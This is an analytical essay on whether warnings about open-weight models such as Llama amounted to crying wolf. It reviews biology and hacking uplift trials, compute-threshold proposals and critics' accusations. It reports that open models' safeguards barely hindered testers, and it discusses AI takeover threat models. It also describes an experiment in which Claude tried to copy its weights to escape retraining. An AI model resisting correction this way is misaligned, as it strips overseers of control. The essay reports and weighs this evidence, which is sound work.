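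Neither exercise had a group that used only a search engine, so neither could show how much the chatbots had added. Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and other researchers made this criticism of such studies in 2024, when they set out how to assess the marginal risk of open models. Suppose that 80% of people with a chatbot find a piece of information. That is alarming if only 10% of people with a search engine find it, but not if 75% do.

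The criticism applies more strongly to the first exercise than to the second, in which Gopal and colleagues tested whether safeguards would survive the release of the weights. Comparing two copies of one model is a reasonable way to test that. But they also drew a conclusion about mass death from future models, which required evidence that a lack of information was what stopped would-be attackers.

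The four warnings from 2023 therefore concerned different models:

| Warning | Harm feared | Expected from |
|---|---|---|
| Senators, June | Fraud, spam, malware, harassment | LLaMA itself |
| Soice and colleagues, June | A deliberate pandemic | Chatbots of 2023 and larger models |
| Elmore, September | Dangerous capabilities, not specified | Llama 2, and later models more so |
| Gopal and colleagues, October | Biological weapons and mass death | Future models |

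None of them came with a date or a probability.

Two trials published in January 2024 supplied the missing comparison with internet access alone. In one, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, gave small teams up to seven weeks to plan a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had a language model. Experts rated how workable the plans were, and their ratings showed no statistically significant difference between the two groups.

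OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had taken some biology. It randomly assigned each person to use the internet alone or with GPT-4, and the biologists got a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 improved the biologists' average score by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. OpenAI called this at most a mild improvement, and it was not statistically significant. Gary Marcus objected that some differences would have been significant under a less strict statistical test. With about 25 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

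These trials are strong evidence against the fear that Llama 2 itself could help someone start a pandemic, though they do not prove that language models were harmless. GPT-4 was considerably more capable than Llama 2, and even without refusals it gave biologists little detectable help with planning. Meta ran a similar trial before releasing Llama 3.1, with teams of two and an internet-only group, and also reported no significant benefit from the model.

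A week after the release of Llama 3.1, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, published a report on open-weight models, as President Biden had ordered the year before. The agency found too little evidence either to restrict such models or to rule out restricting them later. It recommended that the government collect evidence on marginal risk, decide in advance what findings would call for action, and be ready to act. The agency thus rejected the case for immediate restrictions but did not declare the warnings about future models false.

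### What people did with Llama

More misuse came to light after the first few months, and Transformer collected examples in late 2024. Researchers at Indiana University found AI hacking tools on the dark web, many of them based on versions of Llama 2 without its safeguards. The security company CrowdStrike suspected that someone had used Llama 2 in a break-in at a North American financial firm in 2023. Another security company found an extortionist who said Llama had helped him sort through the data he had stolen, though not with the hacking. Meta's own researchers reported that Llama 3 could automate "moderately persuasive" phishing conversations.

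Military use is the best-known case. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese military researchers had built tools on Llama. Meta replied that its licence did not allow this, and a few days later it opened the models to the US military. The episode confirms that Meta could not choose its users, as Özcan and colleagues note. But it is weaker evidence of harm, because Chinese companies were already training their own good models, which the army could have used instead.

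Sexual abuse imagery is a serious misuse of open AI models, but it doesn't come from the Llama models, which produce text. The senators had cited pornographic fakes of real people made with Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, to show what could happen when a company publishes a model. The misuse of Stable Diffusion is good evidence that openness can do lasting damage. The nearest equivalent with Llama was people using LLaMA to build sexually explicit chatbots, which the Washington Post reported in June 2023.

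The senators were therefore right about several kinds of misuse. Spam and fraud with language models became common, and criminals did adopt Llama, but nobody has shown that Llama caused much of it. Criminals also used ChatGPT, which was easier to use and usually better. In their letter, the senators identified real but limited harms, gave no estimate of their size, and asked sensible questions, which hardly amounts to a false alarm. Elmore's statement that the current models were "fundamentally unsafe" seems less accurate, at least if readers took it to mean a danger to many lives.

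Özcan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the world had not yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but that nobody should mistake this for evidence of safety. That goes a little too far. Years of availability to anyone with a suitable computer, without such misuse, are good evidence about the safety of Llama 2 and models of similar ability, though poor evidence about the much more capable models that Gopal and colleagues had warned about.

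### Newer trials in biology

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) is the best test so far of whether AI helps beginners in a laboratory. Researchers assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with either the internet alone or the internet and language models from mid-2025. They mainly measured how many completed three core tasks used in producing a virus.

| Result | With language models | Internet only |
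|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Grew cells successfully, among those who stayed to the end | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) |

Hardly anyone in either group succeeded, which is reassuring, but nine successes in total are too few to measure the models' effect precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. People with language models did better at four of the five tasks, but the difference was clear only for growing cells, and only among participants who completed the study. With several tasks tested, one may show a difference by chance, so this is only a hint of a benefit.

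The results were different for computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covers 57 novices, who answered questions about viruses and molecular biology or, if they could program, did longer tasks with code. Those with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The two trials are compatible, because models can give beginners much better answers about biology without giving them the manual skill and experience that laboratory work takes. A commenter on Elmore's protest had made a similar point in 2023, asking how a model trained on text could help with work that depends on sight, smell and touch.

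The laboratory trial is the better guide to what an amateur could do with the open models of 2025. It is less informative about the more capable models of late 2026 and provides little evidence about trained biologists, who already have the skills the novices lacked.

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI compared it with existing open models. It first trained gpt-oss further to make it as dangerous as possible in biology, imitating what a determined group might do after release. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's researchers compared this altered version with o3, a closed model that the company had judged to be below its threshold for high risk. The altered version was slightly better than o3 on one biology test and worse on all the others. On most tests, an existing open model already scored at or near the level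 of the version OpenAI planned to release. The researchers concluded that gpt-oss added "minimal marginal risk". They also acknowledged that they had not trained the rival models in the same way, so they were underestimating what people could do with those models. If so, the marginal risk of gpt-oss would be even smaller than their comparison suggested.

The reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every developer compares its model only with the best open one already available, each release can look harmless while the total risk keeps growing. For example, if each new model is 10% more useful to an attacker than the last, no single developer adds much, but after ten releases attackers have something about 2.6 times as useful as what they started with. A regulator who cares about the total risk also has to compare new models with a fixed baseline, such as an internet search without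 AI.

### Chinese models a few months behind

Meta no longer makes the most capable open models. As of 3 December 2026 the leader was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Raschka measures how far such models trail closed ones by taking an open model's score on a general capability index and finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high:

| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
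|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo, the best American open model, 177 days. The real gap is larger if companies have more capable models that they have not released. A three-month lag in 2026 is also very different from one in 2024, because the models ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro can work on their own for long periods, whereas those ahead of Llama 3.1 mostly answered questions and wrote short programs.

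AISI's tests in July 2026 suggest that the gap in hacking ability was narrowing too. The institute gave models 70 short security tasks, from ones a technically minded beginner could do to ones that take an expert, and had them attack simulated computer networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. In a 32-step simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. In 2025 the institute had found a gap of six to ten months.

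The simulated networks had no defenders, so the models would do worse against a well-protected company. But attackers would not have to pay much to try. A long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a slightly weaker open model. The institute's testers found that the open models' safeguards hardly hindered them.

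AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get an open model of similar ability. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the institute had seen. If the gap of four to seven months held, open models would catch up with them between August and November. The institute cautioned that its results could not predict this, and the first evidence pointed to a longer delay. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the British and American governments tested Kimi K3 in July and found it the best open model at attacking software, but far behind the leading American models. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that they tested whether a model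 can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 could not complete the hardest levels, but it never refused to help.

The warnings about future open models look much stronger in cybersecurity than in biology, where the best trial found no clear benefit to beginners. A model can do cybersecurity work itself, without a laboratory or manual skill, and government testers have found open models doing more of it every few months. The protesters of 2023 did not specify this danger, but they correctly said that later open models would have more dangerous capabilities and that nobody could recall them.

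### Did Llama set a precedent?

Some people opposed the release of harmless models because they feared that if Meta made a habit of publishing weights, it and others would continue when the models became dangerous.

Llama did influence other developers. DeepSeek's first large language model closely followed Llama's design, and thousands of programmers learned to work with open models by using Llama. But Chinese companies also had their own reasons to publish weights. Moonshot had so many customers for Kimi K3 that it stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after the launch because it lacked the computers to serve them. *China’s Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (Krywko, 2026) points out that publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own computers and spreads it much further. Moonshot would have had this incentive even if Meta had kept every Llama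 model private. Withholding Llama in 2023 might have delayed today's open models, but it probably would not have prevented them.

Meta became more selective about which models it published. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark, the first of a new family of models, and kept the weights private. In August it published Muse Glimmer, a group of small models for laptops, with an essay in which Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026) suggests that Meta was also trying to regain momentum after its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September the company would not say whether it would publish its newer Muse Spark 1.3.

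On 15 October Meta published Muse Spark Open, a large model with 816 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) states that the model had extra safety training because its weights are open, and that it met the thresholds for release in Meta's framework for severe risks. Meta published detailed results with the model and promised a full evaluation report soon. Outsiders still couldn't see the evidence until the release was irreversible, but this was an improvement on Llama 4 in 2025. According to Özcan and colleagues, Meta had published no assessment of Llama 4 against its own framework.

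Meta's critics had feared that it would publish every model, but by late 2026 it was keeping its most capable one, Muse Wonder, private. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, gave security and performance as the reasons. Meta also has a commercial reason to keep its best model private, so the decision does not prove that the company now agrees with the protesters. But Meta decides case by case whether to publish weights and tests for severe risks first, which is close to what the senators had asked about in 2023.

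### When does openness become dangerous?

Some people who are most worried about AI think campaigning against open models was a mistake, or at least premature. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies how AI systems might escape human control, made this case in 2025 in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*. Anthropic had just said it could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Greenblatt asked what would happen if somebody published the weights of a model that could do this.

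Greenblatt estimated that it would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, meaning on average across all possible outcomes. In most years nobody would die. Most of the expected deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people. Each additional 0.1% chance of such a pandemic per year adds 30,000 expected deaths, so his total corresponds to an additional chance of about 0.33% per year. He calls the estimate very uncertain because it depends on how many reasonably competent people want to start a pandemic.

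He nevertheless thought that publishing such a model would probably do more good than harm. Open weights let researchers outside the big companies study how to make AI safe and make the public more aware of what AI can do. Both could reduce the risk of an AI takeover, which he put at roughly 30%. He estimated that takeover and related dangers would kill perhaps 20% of humanity in expectation, or about 1.6 billion people. On those figures, a year of open release would prevent at least as many expected deaths as it causes if it reduced the larger danger by one part in 16,000.

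The conclusion depends heavily on how likely one thinks a takeover is. For someone who expects AI to kill 0.1% of humanity, or about 8 million people, open models would have to reduce that danger by one part in 80 to make up for the same 100,000 deaths. So the people most afraid of AI have the strongest reason to tolerate open models, if the models help safety research. A reader of Greenblatt's essay doubted that they did, noting that safety researchers had hardly used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. Greenblatt agreed that the benefit was uncertain. He called publication a "large tax in blood" and would not campaign for it.

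Greenblatt also rejected the argument from precedent, which was that fighting the release of fairly safe models would make it easier to stop dangerous ones later. He did not want people to start a big political fight over a demand they did not much believe in. One reader replied that some people should object in advance, so that they would have credibility after things went wrong. But if things did not go wrong fairly soon, the objectors would instead have the record of false claims that Elmore's critic had feared.

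Greenblatt thought open release would probably become a mistake once models could speed up AI research substantially, perhaps making progress in algorithms 1.5 times as fast, or could survive and copy themselves without human help. He also expected the danger from biological weapons to grow much larger once models could help invent new ones, rather than just help amateurs make known ones.

The blogger Scott Alexander reached a similar position by a different route in the summer of 2026, just after Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Meta and more than a hundred other companies signed a letter supporting open weights. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he called himself neutral. He expected open models to cause serious harm eventually, but argued that governments hate preparing for disasters and overreact once one has begun. He therefore thought prevention was worth the effort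 only where the first disaster would be too late to act. He counted an AI takeover as such a case, because a clever AI would hide its intentions until it could win. With hacking, however, he expected criminals to do some billions of dollars of damage and governments to then ban open models, long before the internet collapsed.

Alexander extended the argument to biological attacks. Most terrorists who have tried them were so incompetent that the median attack killed nobody. He argued that AI would make such attacks twice as deadly before it made them a thousand times deadlier, and he expected a government to panic as soon as an AI-assisted anthrax attack killed two people. He conceded the best objection, which is that attacks are rare and AI improves quickly, so a large attack might become possible before any small one happens.

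The irreversibility that the senators and protesters complained about creates another difficulty. A ban after the first disaster stops new releases but does not remove the models people have already downloaded. Alexander's plan works if the first disaster involves one of the most capable models people can download, because more dangerous ones would still be private. It fails if the first attacker uses an old model, or if nobody tries anything for two years while developers publish several better ones. The plan also relies on closed models staying about six months ahead, so that their developers can warn of what is coming, but by Raschka's measure the lead was only about three months in December.

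Greenblatt guessed that large companies and governments would probably not want to publish models that could substantially speed up AI research. Meta kept Muse Wonder private, which fits that guess. But Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a leading closed model released only 64 days earlier. That is a reason to doubt that every company will stop publishing in time.

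## How the accusation spread and how it was answered

People who feared AI expected to be accused of crying wolf before most critics made the accusation. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. That year Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, wrote that such efforts might have succeeded too soon.

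Ó hÉigeartaigh thought that AI able to threaten humanity was probably more than ten years away, and perhaps more than 20 or 30. He imagined people in 2028 looking back on years of benefits and some serious harms, but nothing close to extinction, and finding the "2023 furore" a bit silly. They would remember it the way many people remember *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report, as a failed prophecy of collapse. The worst danger would then be just beginning, and leaders who remembered how silly the earlier warnings had looked would be harder to persuade. He advised his colleagues to say plainly that they did not know when dangerous AI would arrive, and not to antagonize researchers working on present harms, who would probably look right in five years.

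One reader replied that AI would do so many impressive things by 2033 that few people would think the warnings had been foolish. Ó hÉigeartaigh called this a strong counter-argument. Another reader expected the opposite, because people who benefit from impressive and apparently harmless products become less willing to believe in a danger. The critics went on to argue something closer to the second reader's view, and they did so before 2028.

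### Llama 3.1 and the "crying wolf problem"

Dean Ball, an American policy writer who later worked in Donald Trump's White House, made the accusation in July 2024, citing the release of Llama 3.1. He wrote that AI safety advocates had assured everyone that models like this would be a major danger. He pointed to a Center for AI Safety proposal that would in effect have banned much weaker open models, and to a report for the US State Department whose recommendations would have made publishing such a model a felony. He wrote that supporters of strict compute limits were "looking, frankly, a bit silly", but allowed that the next generation of models might prove them right.

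A reader answered that few people had said such things, and that most of the safety advocates he followed did not think models of GPT-4's class could cause a catastrophe. Ball replied that quite mainstream organizations had called such models dangerous, some within the past nine months. Ball was right that mainstream organizations had proposed limits set below the level of Llama 3.1, but he treated those proposals as claims that disaster was certain to follow, and most of the organizations had not claimed that.

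Another reader, who claimed to evaluate such models for the US government, wrote that even Llama 2 was dangerous, in ways too harmful to publish. Ball found this hard to believe of a model that millions of people had already experimented with. Others cannot check a warning based on secret evidence, even if it is sincere, and by December 2026 no disaster involving Llama 2 had become public.

Ball also relied on Meta's own safety tests, which had found no serious danger. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington lobbying group, objected in *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* (2024) that, as far as the group could tell, Meta had tested only the version with safeguards. Researchers had stripped the safeguards from Llama 2 for $200. Meta's results were therefore weak evidence about what people could do with the published weights. The years of public use since then are better evidence,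 because they include use of versions without safeguards.

That December the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose told a panel that safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem". He said people were starting to discount their predictions because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". Roose was claiming both that the predictions had failed and that people were starting to discount them, and either could be true without the other. On the same panel the investor Sarah Guo said people had once thought trains and electricity would end the world too.

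### Disappointment with GPT-5

The accusation reached the White House after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Altman had said the model felt like a "PhD-level expert" in every subject and made him feel useless. It got record scores on tests, but the launch had many technical bugs, and many users thought the model was worse than its predecessors in daily use.

*The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, the introduction to a set of interviews for MIT Technology Review, quotes two of Trump's advisers. David Sacks said, "The Doomer narratives were wrong." Sriram Krishnan called the notion of imminent artificial general intelligence harmful and "now effectively proven wrong".

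This was a weak inference. The boasts that GPT-5 failed to live up to came from the head of the company selling it, and one disappointing product is little evidence about the next ten years. OpenAI's models were improving quickly again within months, and in November 2026 the company itself proposed limits on how far AI should exceed human ability.

The interviewer spoke to 20 people who study AI safety or campaign for it. Most now expected dangerous systems slightly later than they had a year earlier. The researcher Jeffrey Ladish said, "Thank God we have more time". This shift had not changed their basic view. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said that even if human-level AI were 30 years away, many people should be working on its dangers. Stuart Russell said the case for concern "isn’t about imminence".

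Russell's reply works for his own argument, but others in the movement had stressed that the danger was close. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) cites Yoshua Bengio's Senate testimony that people could lose control of AI in as little as a few years. It also attributes to Dario Amodei the claim that AI systems enabling biological weapons were likely within two to three years.

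The three years in Amodei's July 2023 forecast ended in July 2026, so it can now be checked. He told the senators there was a "substantial risk" of such systems, which was milder than Miotti's summary. By May 2025 his company could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 was one of them. But the best laboratory trial found that the models of mid-2025 gave beginners no clear benefit. Amodei was roughly right about when developers would start to take the danger seriously, but nobody has shown that the danger is as large as he feared.

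### Gary Marcus and the own goal

In early 2026 Gary Marcus accused the people he calls doomers of making things worse. He argues that their claims that AI would soon transform the world gave the companies free publicity and helped persuade the White House that language models were vital to the nation's survival. He thinks this may partly explain the government's aggression when Anthropic refused to let it use the company's models for mass surveillance or unsupervised drones. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth turned to OpenAI instead. Marcus quotes the writer Casey Mock, who calls the movement's forecasts "nearly without exception, wrong", but the passage he quotes includes no specific forecasts.

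Roose thought that people were beginning to ignore the warnings, while Marcus thinks that officials believed the part about AI's power and ignored the part about its danger. Both can happen with different audiences. But it is hard to say how much the warnings added to officials' belief in AI's power, because the companies were boasting about it themselves and hundreds of millions of people had tried ChatGPT.

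Marcus had also underestimated the technology. In a draft from the summer of 2025, he wrote that he was hard-pressed to find any field in which language models acted without human intervention. By late 2026 they could work on their own for long periods. If the advocates overstated how soon AI would become powerful, they did so by less than he thought. (Marcus still thinks society should work much harder on AI safety.)

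### A search for failed predictions

Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, a writer who shares the advocates' fears, examined in January 2025 whether they had cried wolf. She began with Guo's remark about trains and electricity. Victorian doctors had worried that the motion of trains could drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers had feared overhead electric wires after several fatal accidents, but she found no serious claim that either invention would end the world. A man in Hawaii did sue in 2008 to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because he thought it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists rejected the idea almost unanimously, whereas many leading AI researchers share the fear of AI. The comparison with trains is therefore a poor reason to dismiss that fear, although the researchers' agreement does not prove it correct.

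Hastings-Woodhouse then looked for specific predictions about AI that had since proved false. She first checked several published accusations of crying wolf, including Roose's, and found no such prediction in any of them. Some cited demands instead, such as the pause letter, the extinction statement and Eliezer Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in TIME. She replied that none of the three contains a date or a claim that AI was an immediate danger at the time.

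The extinction statement is the easiest to defend, because it contains neither a forecast nor a policy. It would be wrong only if the risk did not deserve to be a global priority, and three years without a catastrophe can't settle that. Yudkowsky's article is much closer to a forecast. He wrote that if anyone built a superhumanly smart AI under anything like current conditions, the most likely result was that everyone on Earth would die. He wanted governments to shut down all large training runs indefinitely and, if necessary, to bomb data centres that broke the ban.

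Yudkowsky forecast disaster if anyone builds an AI that is smarter than people at everything. Nobody has yet, so the forecast has not failed. He has repeatedly declined to say when he expects the disaster, and Hastings-Woodhouse writes that this can be seen as a credit to him or as "a ginormous cop-out". He also wanted to stop training runs that have since produced many useful models and no catastrophe, which counts against his ban as it does against the limit in the pause letter.

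She also asked on Twitter for examples of failed predictions. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and she admits that her followers come disproportionately from her own side of the debate. Nothing they sent met her standard, which she admits was high. She concluded that the movement as a whole had not cried wolf, although some of its members had made mistakes that helped the accusers.

Her search is good evidence that failed predictions are rarer than critics suggest, since a critic who knew of a clear one would surely have quoted it. But it missed a candidate, a remark by Ladish that the blogger 1a3orn had reported a year earlier. Ladish wanted the government to prevent the release of Llama 2 and, according to 1a3orn, thought the model was more likely to do over a billion dollars of damage than less than a million.

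Ladish's statement specifies the system and the amount but gives no date. No one has added up the damage, and scams could easily have pushed it past a million dollars, in which case neither of his two outcomes occurred. But the documented cases fall far short of a billion dollars. Ladish probably overestimated the danger badly, though one outcome can't disprove a statement about probabilities.

Another drawback of Hastings-Woodhouse's strict standard is that anyone can avoid the charge of crying wolf by warning vaguely enough. She concedes that people have every right to be suspicious of a disaster that can be put off forever, so she set a test for her own side. If AI capable of disempowering humanity does not appear within ten years (by January 2035), she thinks it will be fair to say that the movement cried wolf. Most people in this dispute have offered less. But the test commits only her,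 and Toner's argument would still stand if no such AI had appeared by then.

Hastings-Woodhouse advised advocates to stress their uncertainty and to present proposed laws as protection against a possible disaster. One reader objected that politicians do not act urgently on hedged language. This reader put the chance that advanced AI would end in doom at about 90%, and was willing to be accused of crying wolf if humanity survived, because one-in-ten outcomes are not that uncommon. But if advanced AI arrives and humanity survives, that will be much stronger evidence against this forecast than against Evan Hubinger's estimate of 10%. It will favour a sceptic who put the risk at 1% over this reader by a factor of almost ten.

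### Limits that existing models had already passed

The accusers' strongest evidence comes from proposed laws. In January 2024, 1a3orn collected several of them to rebut the common assurance that safety groups wanted to restrict only a handful of future models. 1a3orn wrote that many such groups had pushed for rules that would have criminalized publishing models people were already using.

Most of the proposals depended on training compute, which one can estimate from two numbers that developers often publish. For each token, or piece of text, in the training data, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations again. That makes about six per parameter per token:

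training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The largest Llama 2 has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

The Future Society's *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023) is a plan for the EU's AI law from a think tank that advises governments. It sorts general-purpose models by risk, and the riskiest group begins at 10^23 FLOP of training compute. Two months before the plan came out, Meta had released Llama 2, which took more than eight times that amount. Even GPT-3, from 2020, took about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens.

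The Center for AI Safety used the same figure in 2023 when it advised the US government on which systems to count as powerful. A model would also count if it had 80 billion parameters or scored above 70% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The campaign group PauseAI suggested requiring approval for training runs above a certain size and gave a billion parameters as an example, which is fewer than GPT-2's 1.5 billion.

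Miotti drafted a treaty with two compute limits while working at Conjecture, the company run by Connor Leahy, who had rebuilt GPT-2 as a student. Governments would regulate AI above 10^21 FLOP, which Miotti calls the "Danger Threshold", and ban it above 10^24 FLOP. Outside estimates put GPT-2 roughly at the lower limit.

| Proposal | Limit (FLOP) | What would apply above it |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, 2023 | 10^23 | Requirements that 1a3orn thought open models could not meet |
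| The Future Society, 2023 | 10^23 | Audits, strict security, ability to withdraw the model |
| Miotti, 2023 | 10^24 | Ban on development, possession and use |
| Center for AI Policy, by January 2024 | 3 × 10^24 | Ban on open release |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 | Risk assessment, incident reports, security |
| Center for AI Policy, July 2024 | 10^26 | Licence |

Llama 3.1, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, was over every limit in the table except the last.

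### Were they duties, bans or forecasts?

Defenders reply that most of these rules would have imposed duties on developers rather than bans, and that proposing a duty doesn't mean predicting a disaster. One of Hastings-Woodhouse's readers thought, after a quick look, that basically all the limits were for things like legal liability.

The EU's law fits this description well. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* requires developers of the most capable models to notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, and report serious incidents. A developer can do all of this and still publish the weights. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains that the law is aimed at models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and that compute is only an initial filter for finding them. That filter will catch more models as computing gets cheaper. *Trends in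 Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will be above the EU's compute threshold by the end of 2028, with the number rising faster each year. That growth is a reason to revise the filter, but it doesn't show that anybody raised a false alarm.

The Future Society also proposed duties, and it estimated that only about ten companies would face the full set. But the duties included being able to withdraw a model after release and monitoring its behaviour continuously. 1a3orn pointed out that no developer can do either once people have downloaded the weights. These duties therefore amounted to a ban on open models. The Center for AI Policy's later bill would have had the same effect if Reason describes it correctly, since it would have required open-source projects to verify and track the identity of every user.

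Other proposals were explicit bans. Miotti's treaty would have forbidden people to possess or use any model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Falcon 180B, an open model from the United Arab Emirates, had taken almost four times as much and was already on many people's computers. Two years later, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposed the same limit for new training runs, although 50 to 100 existing models were already above it. Unlike Miotti's treaty, it would have let people keep using open models they already had, since nobody could stop them.

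The State Department report that Ball cited came from a small company, Gladstone AI, which had consulted more than 200 people, according to VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines*. Press summaries such as Sumability's *State Department Report Warns of AI Risks, Proposes New Safeguards* list a ban on publishing powerful models among its recommendations. The recommendations were never American policy; Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) state on the first page of *Defense in Depth* that they alone are responsible for its contents.

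1a3orn was right that several groups had sought rules under which nobody could legally have published existing models. "Criminalize" is too strong for some of these rules, which were closer to product regulation, but their practical effect on open models would have been much the same.

It is harder to say whether the limits were also forecasts. The Center for AI Policy's first proposal, in 2023, was to require a government licence for any model that scored above 70% on MMLU, just over Llama 2's 68.9%. When readers of *Introducing the Center for AI Policy* attacked the proposal, the centre conceded that probably no existing model could cause a catastrophe. It said it had deliberately set the threshold well below the dangerous level so that a regulator would have authority over any model that might be dangerous. That defence is coherent, but the centre also said of models better than Llama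 2 that "it seems plausible that they could be bootstrapped into something dangerous". Developers have since published many such models, and people have built all kinds of things with them without causing a catastrophe, so the centre's judgment of where danger might begin looks wrong.

One of the readers gave a better argument for a low limit. Developers keep making training more efficient, so the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 10^27 FLOP with today's methods, and efficiency doubles every year. After ten years, training will be about a thousand times more efficient, and 10^24 FLOP will be enough. A law that has to last ten years without amendment would therefore need a limit a thousand times lower than today's danger level.

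This explains why somebody might choose a limit far below anything dangerous, but it does not justify applying that limit at once. The same reader suggested starting at a chosen level and halving the limit every year, which would have allowed the harmless models of the first few years. A fixed compute limit can also miss dangerous models. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a developer can get more ability out of a model without exceeding the limit, either by letting it reason for longer or by training it on a larger model's output.

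The Center for AI Policy raised its own proposed limit. By January 2024 it wanted to forbid the open release of models above 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and by July it would have required a licence only above 10^26, about 33 times as much. Under the later version, Llama 3.1 would have needed only registration and basic tests. The center had said in advance that it might raise the limit as open models improved, which partly answers the complaint that such limits are always set just above the current models. But when Llama 3.1 came out, the center criticized Meta's tests without mentioning that its own earlier limits would have prevented the open release of much weaker models.

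### Loud voices, errors and exaggerations

Defenders concede some cases. One reply to Hastings-Woodhouse alleged that StopAI, a protest group, had claimed that any model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP could suddenly cause human extinction, had demanded the deletion of all such models, and had later removed the claim from its website. She could not verify this but was not surprised by it. 1a3orn had recorded a similar demand from a group of that name. If the account is accurate, StopAI raised a clear false alarm. Hastings-Woodhouse asked critics not to judge a whole movement by its fringe.

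That is a fair request about StopAI, but it does not cover the compute limits. The Center for AI Safety organized the extinction statement, so it is not a fringe group. It proposed a limit as low as StopAI's, though its demands were much milder.

Safety advocates disagree about how responsible they are for one another's claims. In the argument over the Center for AI Policy's launch, one participant complained that misleading claims were coming from the heads of well-funded organizations as well as from strangers on the internet. Another replied that he would say what he believed and felt no duty to protect anyone else's reputation. A movement without formal membership or a spokesman can't stop people from exaggerating in its name, but its better-known advocates can correct exaggerations in public, and outsiders can reasonably blame them if they don't.

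In at least one case somebody did cry wolf. In December 2024 researchers at Anthropic and other organizations published an experiment in which they told the model Claude that they would retrain it to obey harmful requests. In some runs Claude tried to copy its weights to escape the retraining. A popular Twitter account announced that Anthropic had caught Claude trying to steal its weights, and that readers and everyone they loved might be dead soon. One of the researchers objected that the post implied an escape attempt in the real world, and wished the account would stop. Another reader defended the post, which quoted the researchers almost word for word and linked to their announcement. A third compared the post to drugging a man until he attacks someone and then reporting only the attack.

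The third reader is right that the post left out the most important fact. This is one of the clearest cases of exaggeration by someone arguing for caution. Still, it is hard to call the exaggeration deliberate, because the account's owner may believe the post.

The compute limits look more like a mistake. When the Center for AI Policy launched, it said its proposed rules would not affect the vast majority of AI developers. Critics replied that thousands of people were modifying Llama 2, and that one of the triggers, training on more than a trillion tokens, would cover almost every recent open model. One called the center's claim "simply a lie". Another thought the staff were probably honestly mistaken, and a third answered that an honest mistake was no better, because a research organization's whole job was to think its proposals through.

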